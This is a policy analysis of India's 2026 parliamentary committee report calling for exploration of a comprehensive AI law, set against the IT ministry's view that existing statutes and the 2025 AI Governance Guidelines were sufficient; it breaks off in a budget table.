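# India's Parliamentary Committee and the Case for a Comprehensive AI Law (2026)

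## The committee, its inquiry and the laws in dispute

On 30 March 2026 the Indian Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of artificial intelligence. It made the request in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), its 27th report since the 2024 election (the 27th Report). The committee oversees the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy and at the time held that India's existing laws were enough. In October 2026 MeitY's minister said the time to regulate AI had come, but by early December the ministry had not published the consultation paper it had promised.

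In this debate, a comprehensive AI law means a single Act of Parliament that governs AI across sectors. The government could instead amend existing statutes, write new rules under them, or publish guidelines without changing the law.

### What a standing committee can do

India's Parliament has a directly elected lower house, the Lok Sabha, and an upper house, the Rajya Sabha. Its departmentally related standing committees, each of which oversees a fixed group of ministries, date from 1993, according to the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs' *Manual of Parliamentary Procedures in the Government of India*. Under the Lok Sabha's rules, such a committee has at most 31 members. The Speaker of the Lok Sabha nominates 21 and the Chairman of the Rajya Sabha nominates ten. Ministers may not be members. Terms last no more than a year, so the Speaker and the Chairman appoint the members of every committee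 again each autumn, usually keeping many of the same people.

The committee that wrote the 27th Report had 30 members and one vacant seat. Its chair, Nishikant Dubey, belongs to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which leads the government. Its members included opposition politicians such as Priyanka Chaturvedi of the Shiv Sena (UBT), a regional party from Maharashtra.

A standing committee mostly examines budget requests, annual reports and any Bills that the presiding officers send to it. It may not consider day-to-day administration. The committee chose the subject of the AI inquiry itself, so its members had no draft law to improve or reject.

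A standing committee's recommendations do not bind the government. The rules give its reports "persuasive value" and treat them as considered advice. In January 2026, Dubey told the news agency ANI that the committee would make suggestions and the government would then decide (Asianet Newsable, *Parliamentary panel on IT to present report on AI in Budget Session*, 2026).

The ministry must reply to the report. The Lok Sabha's rules on standing committees set no deadline for the reply and no penalty for a late one, but the working limit is three months. The Committee on Papers Laid on the Table, a separate Lok Sabha committee, applied that limit to the agriculture department, whose reply was due by 22 March 2023 and came more than five months late. In an earlier case, the reply came within three months. The rural development minister told the Lok Sabha that a reply to a report of 2 May 2012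 had gone to the committee on 1 August, according to a statement held by Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian legal documents. If the same limit applies to the 27th Report, MeitY's reply was due around the end of June 2026.

After the government replies, the committee writes an action-taken report that reviews each answer. In a 2023 report, for example, the Standing Committee on Finance sorted its recommendations into those the government had accepted, those the committee no longer wished to press, those where it rejected the government's answer, and those still awaiting a final reply. According to the Lok Sabha's *Parliament of India*, these reports put unresolved differences between a committee and the government on record. Direction 73A in the Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Directions by the Speaker* (2019) also requires each minister to make a statement in the house every six months on how far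 the ministry has implemented its committee's recommendations. A ministry can refuse a recommendation outright and face little more than political embarrassment, but it must refuse in writing and then account for the refusal in the house.

Yearly turnover also weakens the committee's follow-up. The presiding officers announced new committees on 3 October 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Trivedi, Ghosh Dastidar Get Key House Panels* (2026) reported, and the new terms began on 26 September. IANS's *Department-related Parliamentary Standing Committees reconstituted for 2026-27* (2026) lists Dubey among the ordinary members of the commerce committee. Any action-taken report on AI adopted during the new term will come from a newly nominated panel, which may care more or less about an AI law than the one that asked for it.

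### Five hearings and a half-hour adoption

The inquiry ran for nearly fifteen months. The minutes at the back of the 27th Report list the dates, hours and witnesses.

| Sitting | Length | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2025 | 2 h 7 min | MeitY; Bhashini (the government's language-translation programme); NASSCOM; Amazon Web Services |
| 5 March 2025 | 2 h 31 min | MeitY; New and Renewable Energy; Financial Services; Revenue |
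| 26 June 2025 | 3 h 10 min | MeitY; Home Affairs; Defence, with its research organisation; Power |
| 5 January 2026 | 3 h 8 min | MeitY; Telecommunications; Tourism; Culture; Legal Affairs; Agriculture; Sports |
| 27 January 2026 | 3 h 15 min | MeitY; Civil Aviation and its regulators; Corporate Affairs; Revenue and the tax boards; Personnel; the Serious Fraud Investigation Office, Enforcement Directorate and Central Bureau of Investigation |
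| 27 March 2026 | 30 min | None (adoption of the report) |

That comes to about fourteen hours of sittings before the one that adopted the report, and the committee spent part of the June session on four unrelated reports. Much of the testimony concerned how departments use AI or plan to, and the 27th Report is mostly a survey of government projects rather than an inquiry into regulation. Tourism officials described AI tools for the Incredible India website, sports officials talked about scouting talent, and the tax boards explained how they look for fraud.

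Regulation came up mainly in the members' questions. On 9 January 2025 they asked about copyright, algorithmic bias and whether the rules for online platforms needed amending. In June they raised the need to amend the penal code to cover crimes committed with AI, and in January 2026 they asked about a framework for AI regulation. Home Ministry officials went further than most witnesses in June 2025, when they called for enforceable national standards to keep algorithms free from bias and a mandate for social media companies to use AI to screen out deepfakes and scams.

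The only witnesses from outside government appeared on the first day. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, and Amazon Web Services, the American cloud company, each sent two policy staff. The minutes list them, together with the head of Bhashini, as experts and stakeholders. The report's introduction omits them, mentioning only MeitY for that day and thanking only the ministries. The minutes record only that the witnesses answered most of the members' queries, so what they argued is unknown. This evidence does not show whether industry influenced the recommendation or resisted it.

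The committee heard from the departments that buy and run AI systems, including the police and the armed forces, and from firms that sell technology. Its witness lists include no rights groups, independent academics, publishers or victims of AI-enabled fraud, and nobody whose job is to document harm from those systems. The committee could have called such witnesses. The Lok Sabha's rules let a standing committee draw on expert and public opinion, and the Lok Sabha Secretariat's directions let it take evidence from experts and interested parties on its own initiative or at their request.

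The 27th Report carries no note of dissent. Standing committee reports are supposed to rest on broad consensus, but a member who objects may attach such a note, which the committee must present with the report. The minutes of 27 March record that the committee adopted the draft with "slight modifications" and authorised Dubey to finalise it. He presented it to the Lok Sabha three days later, and it reached the Rajya Sabha the same day.

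That unanimity deserves only modest weight. Ten of the committee's 30 members attended, including the chair. The Speaker's directions call for the chair to read a draft aloud and put each paragraph to the committee, but that is not possible for a 229-page report in half an hour, so the members presumably relied on copies sent round beforehand. An apparent error remained in the published introduction, which gives the subject of the inquiry as "Artificial Technology". The members were also only asking the government to explore a law, which is easy to agree to. Still, a committee under a ruling-party chair put the idea of an AI statute on the parliamentary record while the ruling party's own ministry was saying that India did not need one, and it must have done so deliberately.

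### Acts, rules and guidelines

Much of what follows turns on the difference between three kinds of instrument.

An Act is a law that both houses of Parliament have passed and the President has approved. It can create a criminal offence, set up a regulator, give people a right to compensation or place duties on the government. Acts are slow to make and change.

A ministry writes rules under a power that an Act gives it. Rules have the force of law, and the ministry can issue or amend them quickly because it does not first have to win a vote in Parliament. But a rule cannot go further than its parent Act allows. If an Act empowers a ministry to set duties for online platforms, the ministry cannot use that power to impose duties on a hospital that buys a diagnostic model.

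Guidelines are advice. A ministry can publish them without any parent Act, and a company that ignores them breaks no law by doing so.

The Lok Sabha's Committee on Subordinate Legislation, which has up to fifteen members, examines the rules that ministries are required to lay before the house. It must consider whether a rule deals with something that belongs in an Act of Parliament, whether it bars the jurisdiction of the courts, and whether it makes an unusual or unexpected use of the power under which it was made. If the committee objects to a rule, it can report that the rule should be amended or annulled. Parliamentary procedure therefore provides a way to test the complaint that a ministry is legislating by rule.

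Four existing instruments matter most to the dispute. The oldest is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), India's main statute on computer crime and online platforms. It covers intermediaries, which are services that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks. An intermediary has a safe harbour, or protection from liability for what its users post, if it meets certain duties. MeitY relied on those duties in January 2026 when it sent a notice to the social network X over obscene images made with the AI tool Grok. Asianet Newsable reported that MeitY alleged X had failed to meet "statutory due diligence obligations" and demanded a report on what X had done to comply.

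The IT Rules, which the government made under the IT Act in 2021 and has amended several times, set out those duties in detail. According to the *Standing Committee Report Summary* by PRS Legislative Research, an independent group in Delhi that explains the work of Parliament, the committee believes these rules provide a framework against hosting unlawful and harmful content, including deepfakes. The rules now use the term "synthetically generated information" for content that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real.

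The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) governs how organisations may handle digital personal data. It is relevant to AI because AI systems take in large amounts of this data, both when developers train them and when companies use them to sort customers or applicants. According to PRS Legislative Research, the committee noted that the Act prohibits unauthorised or excessive data collection and regulates some aspects of profiling and bias.

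The last of the four is the AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released on 5 November 2025 as a national framework for AI. Unlike the other three, they were written for AI from the start and are not legally binding.

The committee noted that the government was formulating a fifth instrument, the Digital India Act, which would create a new central legal framework for AI and other issues. This work had been under way for some time, and by pursuing it the ministry was already conceding, at least on paper, that the statutes of 2000 and 2023 might not be enough.

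## The committee's case for a comprehensive AI law

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology urges the government to explore whether India could have "a comprehensive legislation to prevent the misuse of AI" in the last numbered paragraph of its 27th Report (Part II, paragraph 29). In the same sentence, it asks the government to explore age restrictions for certain platforms.

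The committee makes its case for a comprehensive AI law in a short passage on misuse in the middle of paragraph 29, the report's conclusion. The paragraph begins with fellowships and training labs and ends with dams, power grids and the good that AI could do for India. The committee writes that people should use AI ethically and responsibly, and that it understands several countries already have stringent and binding laws against misuse, though it doesn't name them. It acknowledges that the government is already acting against financial fraud, intimidation and deepfake recordings, and to protect innocent people, "especially women and children".

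The committee's case for a comprehensive AI law is thin because it does not explain why the government's current measures fall short or what a new Act would do that they cannot. The ministries gave the committee the material for a better argument, but the committee did not make that argument.

### Reading the request

"Urge" is a strong word by this committee's standards. In most of the 29 paragraphs of Part II, it hopes that something will happen or asks a ministry to keep it informed. It urges action in only three: paragraph 7, on faster deepfake rules; paragraph 24, on using AI to prevent illegal immigration; and paragraph 29, on exploring legislation and on more AI courses. Because the committee urges only that a law be explored, the government could do everything it asked on legislation by commissioning a feasibility study, even if it then decided against a law.

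The word "misuse" narrows the request further. Fraud, intimidation and deepfakes all involve someone who sets out to hurt someone else. A bank that turns away good customers because its lending model was trained on poor data also harms people, but it has not misused AI in the ordinary sense. A law confined to misuse could be a criminal statute with a few new offences and longer sentences, which would be much narrower than a single Act governing AI across sectors.

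The word "comprehensive" suggests a broader law, and the committee gives a reason for thinking broadly in paragraph 2. It calls AI "horizontal, transversal and cross-sectoral" and says the country should therefore examine the risks together, from market effects to digital rights. In paragraph 1 it singles out misinformation and the state's use of AI in law enforcement and public services. Paragraph 29 no longer reflects this wider concern, and its examples are all things that criminals and bullies do. A drafter working from Part II could defend either a short criminal law or a broad regulatory one, most likely because the committee had not chosen between them.

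The minutes contain little evidence that the committee had debated the choice of a comprehensive law. On the first day of hearings Dubey, the chair, listed dangers that included election manipulation, automated warfare, biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. He ended by calling for collective efforts to "encourage and regulate" the use of AI. Members asked about comprehensive legislation that day, but in connection with data localisation (keeping data inside the country).

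### The missing finding

The committee's own observations and recommendations, printed in bold in Part II of the 27th Report, do not include a finding that the IT Act and the DPDP Act are inadequate against AI scams and deepfakes. Some coverage credited the committee with that finding, but the summary by PRS Legislative Research does not list it either. Part I of the report is a narrative made up largely of written answers from ministries.

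If anything, Part II leans towards the government's account. On deepfakes, the committee repeats MeitY's description of the IT Act and IT Rules as a "stringent framework" against unlawful content. On cybercrime, it asked the Home Ministry whether existing laws could cope. It reproduces the ministry's list of statutes and its claim that India's legal system has responded "proactively", but does not judge whether those statutes work.

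The committee came closest to a complaint in paragraph 19, where it asked how mule accounts, the bank accounts that fraudsters use to move stolen money, had "escaped the ambit of laws". The question was more about banking than AI. The Home Ministry responded by describing reporting portals and detection software, and the committee asked for updates on the software.

Members probably had doubts about existing law, since they urged the government to explore more. But the committee did not state those doubts as a finding, so MeitY can answer paragraph 29 without defending existing law. If the committee had named a section of the IT Act and a kind of fraud that it misses, MeitY would have had to defend that section in its reply.

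The press also described a broader law than the committee requested. Telecomlive's *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*, which appeared before the committee presented its report, referred to a law "to regulate AI". So did Singh (2026), in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*, for the technology-policy site Medianama. Such a law would cover lawful uses of AI, which a law to prevent misuse need not do. Singh's opening line is otherwise more careful than the headline, since it states that the committee wanted the government to "examine the feasibility" of a law.

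The committee cites India's more than 900 million internet users as a sign of the country's strength in AI. The figure appears in Part I under a heading about digitisation and data potential, beside rankings for AI skills and start-ups. It does not measure harm, though it could easily be misread as the number of people a deepfake or scam could reach.

### Rules, a Digital India Act and age limits

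Paragraph 29 is one of several places where the committee touches on regulation. Taken together, its requests cover almost every kind of legal instrument.

| Paragraph | What the committee wants | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Guard rails that suit each AI system and use, with stringent monitoring | None named |
| 7 | Faster action on draft deepfake rules | Rules under the IT Act |
| 8 | News of the final version of an expert report on AI governance | Guidelines |
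| 18 | Early passage of the Digital India Act | An Act replacing the IT Act |
| 29 | Exploration of a comprehensive law against misuse | An Act |
| 29 | Exploration of age restrictions for certain platforms | None named |

These requests are compatible because rules can deal with deepfakes this year while officials spend longer on a Bill. But the committee does not rank the requests or say which duties need an Act and which a ministry could impose by rule.

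Paragraph 3 is the most useful to someone drafting the law. The committee wants guard rails "commensurate for different AI systems and applications", which rules out treating all AI alike. A model that selects taxpayers for investigation would carry heavier duties than a chatbot that plans holidays. But the committee asks MeitY to deliver this through research, support for start-ups, standards, capacity-building, monitoring and accountability, all of which the ministry could claim to be doing under non-binding guidelines.

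Paragraph 7 seems out of date. In it, the committee describes the deepfake rules as a draft on which MeitY had invited comments, and urges the ministry to move ahead with them. Six days after the committee adopted that text, Singh reported that the ministry was already citing new rules for removing deepfakes within three hours. Some of the answers the committee had collected over fifteen months were no longer current.

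The same problem affects the committee's hope, in paragraph 18, that Parliament will soon pass the Digital India Act, which is meant to replace the IT Act. The committee learned about the Act from the Home Ministry's written answers, whose figures run to June 2025. When the committee asked MeitY about India's legal framework for AI, the ministry listed strategy papers, technical standards, the DPDP Act and a safety institute, but did not mention the Digital India Act.

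The committee offered no draft or timetable for the Digital India Act and did not explain what was delaying it. When the IT minister turned towards regulation in October 2026, MeitY promised a consultation paper. Ministries publish those near the start of law-making, so the Act had probably not got far.

The committee also does not explain how the Digital India Act relates to the law it wants explored in paragraph 29. There is little left to explore if the Act will supply the framework for AI. If the committee wants a separate AI statute as well, it should have said what the Digital India Act would leave out. A chapter on AI in a successor to the IT Act would most naturally deal with online platforms and computer crime, while a separate Act could start from the hospital, lender or government department that relies on an AI system. The overlap also lets MeitY tell the committee that work on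 the Digital India Act already answers paragraph 29, and then not publish either law.

The request on age restrictions is vaguer still. The committee asks whether they "could be an option to save people from the misuse of AI". It doesn't specify an age or a way to verify users' ages, and the idea appears nowhere else in Part II. The headline on Singh's story refers to social media platforms, but the committee wrote only "certain platforms", which could equally mean chatbots or apps that generate images.

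The effect of an age limit depends on which service it covers. Barring children from an image generator might stop some of them from making fake nudes of classmates. Barring them from a social network might reduce their contact with strangers and the number of photographs available for others to alter. Neither ban would stop an adult from altering a photograph already online or help a pensioner who gets a call in a cloned voice. Age limits are at best a partial answer for children, and they have little to do with the fraud the committee mentions in the same sentence.

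### A stronger case from the ministries' own evidence

The best evidence for a statute is in Part I and comes from Indian officials. The most direct support came from the Home Ministry, which oversees internal security. The ministry told the committee that existing laws already provide important oversight, but it also wrote that India had yet to enact specific laws for AI and that "robust legal frameworks are needed" to deal with AI's ethical and social effects. When the committee asked how to keep AI in internal security accountable, the ministry called for a gap analysis of existing frameworks and for mandatory guidelines. It added that regulatory frameworks "need to be enacted for safe and ethical usage of AI".

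"Enacted" may be imprecise wording, since officials sometimes use the word for rules. Even so, a ministry that uses AI in policing was asking for binding requirements on its use. The committee left these passages out of Part II, where they would have supported its recommendation better than a reference to unnamed foreign laws.

The Agriculture Ministry gave the best example. Explaining why farmers hesitate to use AI, it wrote that if a system gives bad advice, such as the wrong dose of fertiliser, "it is unclear who is liable for the resulting crop loss". The ministry said it was addressing farmers' concerns through drone subsidies, chatbots in regional languages, training and work on data ownership, but none of these measures dealt with liability. The committee repeated the liability problem in paragraph 27 and asked to hear about the ministry's steps on AI in agriculture.

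Who is liable when an AI system causes harm is already a practical question. In 2025 the government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers use the onset of the monsoon to decide when to sow, so a family can lose its seed if the forecast is bad. The forecasts gave probabilities, and a farmer who relied on a sound forecast and was unlucky has no obvious claim against anyone. But if the developer had tested the model badly, or an official had ignored a warning that it did poorly in one district, the farmer would have to work out whether to pursue the developer, the weather service or the ministry that sent the message. That uncertainty is usually enough to stop someone with two acres from pursuing a claim.

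Investors are in a better position. MeitY told the committee that the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the stock market, had recently amended its regulations on AI. Any firm it regulates is now "solely responsible" for the output of the AI tools it relies on, whether it built or bought them and however widely it uses them. A client who loses money because of a broker's faulty model knows whom to blame, but the farmer, who has suffered the same kind of wrong, does not. Advocates of a statute can therefore argue that protection against bad AI should not depend on which regulator happens to have acted.

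The Department of Legal Affairs, which advises the government on law, also told the committee that many AI systems work as "black boxes" whose decisions people struggle to understand, challenge or audit, which it saw as a serious concern for due process. A right to compensation is of little use to someone who cannot find out how a system reached its decision. An Act could require the organisation using the system to keep records and give reasons.

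Another argument for a law is that voluntary measures are weak. MeitY's list of safeguards includes a fairness standard from the telecommunications department's engineering centre. Under its sensible procedure, an organisation assesses the risk of bias, decides how much is tolerable, then tests the system against that threshold. But the standard is voluntary, and the organisations with the most biased systems have the least reason to apply it. The power sector has faced the same problem. India's electricity authority issued cyber security guidelines in 2021 and later drafted regulations to make such measures enforceable. Advocates of an AI law can argue that the AI Governance Guidelines will eventually have to be made enforceable too.

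Some of this evidence also supports opponents of a comprehensive AI law. The stock market regulator made brokers responsible for their models without such a law, and the electricity authority drafted its regulations without one. Perhaps each regulator should do the same for its own sector, where it knows the firms and the risks. This objection is strong wherever a capable regulator already has the necessary powers. It is weaker in the farmer's case, because the Agriculture Ministry named nobody who could decide liability. A modest statute could address that by setting a default rule on responsibility that applies unless a sector has its own.

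The tools for enforcing an AI law may also not be ready. MeitY told the committee that there were "no accepted conformity standards, evaluation systems, or risk management frameworks" for AI. A law requiring companies to pass a safety audit would be hard to apply if auditors had no agreed test. This is a good argument against some kinds of AI law, but it has little force against a rule on who pays for a crop loss, because courts can decide whether somebody was careless without a certified test.

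The forecaster, the lender and the department with an opaque system all use AI for its intended purpose, and almost none of these arguments is about misuse. The strongest case for a comprehensive law is therefore based on harms that paragraph 29, read literally, does not cover.

### What the committee left open

MeitY told the parliamentary committee that an inter-ministerial committee on AI had existed since April 2024. Its tasks included evaluating current legislation and recommending "amendments or new regulations" to reduce harm from AI. Nearly two years later, the parliamentary committee urged the government to explore a law without mentioning the inter-ministerial committee in Part II. Asking for that committee's conclusions would have been more useful, because Parliament would have learned either what gaps it had found or that it had not done the work.

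A Bill would also need a regulator, and the committee proposes none. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India had recommended an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, according to MeitY's evidence, but the committee does not take up the idea. Without a new body, the job could fall to MeitY, which mainly promotes AI. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years for computing power, start-ups, training and similar purposes. About ₹205 million of that, or 0.2%, is for safe and trusted AI. MeitY would be an awkward enforcer given its focus on promotion, and its enforcement would be weak on that safety budget.

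The committee's call for proportionate guard rails implies risk classes, but the committee does not define them or say who would assign systems to them. Systems whose risk depends on how they are used would be hard to classify. The Home Ministry and the tax department both described software that looks for suspicious patterns in financial data. Such a tool might only suggest which file an officer should read first, or it might help a bank stop a payment. A law would treat these uses alike if it classified the software. If it classified each use instead, it would have to rely on organisations to describe their own practices honestly.

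The committee repeats the farmers' liability problem but suggests no answer. The stock market rule makes the firm using the tool fully liable, which is simple for victims but could be harsh on a small cooperative that buys a model from a large technology company and cannot inspect it. Making the developer liable could be harsh on the developer, which may not know that a customer is using a general-purpose model to recommend fertiliser. Many laws would split liability between them, but then the victim has to prove who did what.

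The penalties depend on which law the committee had in mind. Under the DPDP Act, a company can be fined up to ₹2.5 billion, which may change how a bank or a platform behaves but does not deter a fraudster using a cloned voice and a borrowed bank account. The state needs a criminal offence and police who can trace the money to act against the fraudster, and the Home Ministry told the committee that existing offences already covered identity theft and cheating by impersonation.

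## The government's case in March 2026 that existing laws were enough

By March 2026, MeitY's settled position was that India already had the laws it needed to deal with AI. The ministry said this briefly in written replies that the Parliament of India printed in the 27th Report, and at greater length in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). It accepted that people use AI to defraud and humiliate others, but argued that most of this is already illegal, that amendments could fill the gaps, and that it was too early for a general statute.

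### Laws that do not mention AI

When the committee asked whether the IT Rules dealt with the issues AI raises, MeitY replied that the IT Act "does not distinguish between computer resources and computer resources that use AI". For example, the Act makes it an offence to use a computer to cheat someone by impersonating another person. A prosecutor has to prove the deceit, and it makes no difference whether the fraudster mimicked a voice himself or used a model to clone it.

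This approach has an advantage over a law written for AI. Such a law has to define AI, and a defendant can then argue that his software falls outside the definition. The glossary in the guidelines, for example, describes an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and lawyers could argue at length over whether an old speech synthesiser does that. Under the IT Act, a court doesn't need to decide whether the software is AI.

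When MeitY answered, the IT Rules also listed kinds of unlawful content, such as obscene images and impersonation, regardless of how the content was made. A victim could complain to the platform, which had 24 hours to remove an intimate or impersonating image. If the platform did nothing, the victim could appeal to a committee set up by the government. A platform that neglected its duties lost its safe harbour. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gave much the same account in late March, saying that such platforms were liable "under existing laws".

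MeitY got some details of the law wrong. It told the committee that section 66D of the IT Act penalises offensive messages, including fake news, but section 66D covers impersonation. The section on offensive messages was 66A, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015. The same reply describes the new penal code as a Bill that "proposes" punishments, although the code had been in force since July 2024 and the reply cites the 2025 budget. These errors do not refute MeitY's argument that existing laws were enough, but it should have described those laws correctly.

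MeitY made a similar case for the DPDP Act, saying it had drafted the law with "sufficient flexibility to address changing situations". The Act places duties on any organisation that decides how to use personal data. A company training a model must get consent for a stated purpose and erase the data once it has served that purpose, just as a shop must with its customer list. The government can also place some organisations in a class with heavier duties, including appointing a data auditor and carrying out regular impact assessments. It could presumably add large AI developers to that class without going back to Parliament.

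The flexibility also helps developers. The government may exempt research from the Act, and the Act does not cover data that people have made public themselves. MeitY cited both points as assurance that researchers would have enough data.

The larger difficulty is that the Act "has been enacted but is not yet in force", as MeitY acknowledged in another reply. For the interim, the ministry pointed to section 43A of the IT Act, an older and narrower provision that makes companies liable for careless handling of sensitive data. The new Act's flexibility would be a good reason not to write another law if people could already use it.

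### Waiting for harm, and for the industry

MeitY told the committee that it considers AI in terms of "user harm or derived user harm". On this view, the government should focus on harm to people rather than on the technology itself. An app that identifies crop disease from a photograph and an app that clones voices may use similar methods, but only the voice-cloning app is likely to need a regulator's attention.

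The replies do not define "derived" harm. The term presumably covers people affected by an AI tool they did not use, such as a woman whose face somebody puts in a fake video or an applicant rejected by a bank's model. If "user" meant only the person operating the tool, the test would miss most of the victims the committee had in mind.

A test based on harm also applies only after harm has occurred. That may be tolerable when a court can order compensation for lost money, but much less so when an intimate deepfake has already spread. The guidelines propose gathering evidence so that binding rules can follow where harm turns out to be common. Under their proposal, organisations could report problems to a national database of AI incidents without fear of penalties. But the action plan schedules the database's launch for the medium term, so regulators would start without a count of the harms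 meant to guide them.

MeitY's other reason for waiting was the state of the industry. The guidelines favour voluntary measures over "burdensome regulations during the nascent stage of ecosystem development". The committee itself had found that less than a quarter of Indian firms used AI in any form, and that AI start-ups were "virtually non-existent". A large American company can spread the cost of a compliance team over customers worldwide, while a start-up with eight staff has to take an engineer off the product to handle compliance. MeitY also told the committee that AI changes faster than governments can write rules for it, and this problem would be worst with an Act.

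MeitY's evidence supports this argument less than one might expect. Its list of obstacles to AI adoption includes poor datasets, scarce computing power, high costs, a shortage of skilled people and models that miss India's cultural context, but not regulation, perhaps because India had so little of it. The industry was also maturing quickly. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from February, reports that nearly 90 per cent of start-ups used AI in some form. Under the guidelines, some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, but there is no test for deciding when it is mature enough.

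### From the January draft to the November text

The guidelines took two years to write. An advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser set up a subcommittee in November 2023, and MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025. *AI Governance Guidelines*, a law-firm commentary by Rautray, explains that the draft included a gap analysis of existing law. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the draft emphasised coordination across government to ensure "effective compliance and enforcement".

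The consultation closed on 27 February 2025 and drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a new drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, to review them and write the final text. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the result as a "significantly changed revision".

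One change is that the final text is based on seven principles, or *sutras*. The drafters adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The public consultation had ended almost six months before that report was published, so respondents could not comment on the list.

The principles are trust as the foundation, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most would fit in the preamble to an AI Act. "Innovation over Restraint" sets the direction, but its full wording is milder than its title: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read strictly, this favours innovation only when other considerations are equal, so an official who thinks a system is likely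 to hurt people remains free to restrain it.

The principle comes from banking regulation. The Reserve Bank licenses and inspects banks and can fine them, so it can encourage experiments and step in when one goes wrong. The principle was later extended to every sector, including those where nobody has comparable powers.

### Six pillars, three timescales and two new bodies

The recommendations fall under six pillars.

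| Pillar | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Subsidised computing power, shared datasets, and tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI |
| Capacity building | Training for the public, officials, regulators, police and prosecutors |
| Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws, targeted amendments, common standards, and sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity) |
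| Risk mitigation | An Indian system for classifying risks, the incident database, voluntary codes, and human oversight in critical sectors |
| Accountability | Liability that depends on a firm's role, the risk and the care it took; complaint systems; transparency reports |
| Institutions | An AI Governance Group, an expert committee to advise it, and more resources for the AI Safety Institute |

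Several pillars include what the government calls a techno-legal approach, which means building a legal requirement into the software itself. The guidelines' example is DEPA, a data-sharing system first used in finance, in which data moves only with a digital token recording the person's consent. Adapted for AI training, it could stop a developer from using personal data without permission. No inspector would have to visit, which is attractive in a country with few regulators who understand AI.

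The drafters acknowledge that privacy tools of this kind can make a model perform worse and that DEPA does little about what a model does after training. Software can also enforce only existing rules, so tokens can't be used to determine who pays when a model gives a farmer bad advice unless the law already settles that.

The action plan has three stages. In the short term, the government would set up the new bodies, classify risks, analyse gaps in the law, work out liability and publish a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI. In the medium term, it would publish standards, amend laws, run the incident database and try out sandboxes. In the long term, it would introduce new laws to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities". The stages have no dates, and the nearest thing to a deadline is a suggestion that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule for the accountability measures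 "in the next 9-12 months".

The AI Governance Group would be a small permanent body chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, with members from ministries, regulators and the government's policy think tank. It would coordinate policy, issue guidelines and study gaps in the law. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The guidelines leave enforcement to existing regulators, which is sensible for banks and brokers. But if no regulator supervised a company, the Governance Group could do little more than identify the gap.

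### What the guidelines say about a new law

The drafters concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". Ministers could quote this conclusion against the committee. It is the strongest support for the government's position because experts reached it after a review of the law and a large public consultation.

The drafters' reasoning is more qualified. They write only that existing laws can address "many of the risks". They also see an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of the relevant laws and say the government should amend the IT Act, which they note is more than two decades old.

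Their main worry about the IT Act shows a limit to its technology neutrality. The Act's offences apply to anyone who commits them, but many of its duties and protections apply only to intermediaries, a category from an earlier internet. Parliament defined intermediaries broadly enough to include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, but it is unclear whether the term covers a company whose model writes the content itself. To keep its safe harbour, an intermediary must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter it. A social network can meet that test, but a chatbot that composes a defamatory paragraph probably can't, and the drafters think the immunity "would not be applicable to many types of AI systems". The chatbot's owner might then be liable for the paragraph while escaping the duties that the IT Rules place on intermediaries.

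Another example is India's ban on prenatal tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, which is meant to prevent sex-selective abortion. The drafters want the government to review that statute because people could find out the sex by misusing an AI model that reads radiology images. The ban's purpose is clear enough, but it was written without such models in mind.

The government's best reply is that these are arguments for amending existing laws. A short amendment to the medical statute would deal with foetal scans better than a chapter in a general AI Act, and health officials already know how to enforce that statute. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, took this position when the guidelines came out. According to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*, the government's strategy was to consult widely and to rely on "strengthening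 existing laws". That is more defensible than saying the laws were already enough. It also fits MeitY's new rules on synthetically generated information, which single out computer-made content as the older rules had not.

The government's position depended on an unfinished review, which was already the job of the inter-ministerial committee on AI. The January 2025 draft reported a gap analysis, and the November guidelines asked for another. In February 2026, six weeks before the 27th Report, the Press Information Bureau was still describing an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review and acknowledging "insufficient clarity" about how to divide liability among developers, the organisations that deploy AI and end-users. MeitY could reasonably say in March that nobody had shown a separate law to be necessary, but it had not shown that existing laws were enough. By October, its own minister was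 saying that the time to regulate had come.

### The AI Safety Institute and its budget

Relying on guidelines required technical knowledge, which the IndiaAI Safety Institute was responsible for supplying. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the institute's launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It has a small centre inside the IndiaAI Mission, and universities, research bodies and companies take on projects.

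Under the guidelines, the AI Safety Institute should test AI systems, draft standards, study risks, advise regulators, train officials, develop tools for the police and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It has no power to demand access to a model or block a release, so a developer can refuse to cooperate and still release its model.

The money comes from the Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar. MeitY gave the committee this breakdown of the five-year budget, in crore (one crore is ten million).

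| Component | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
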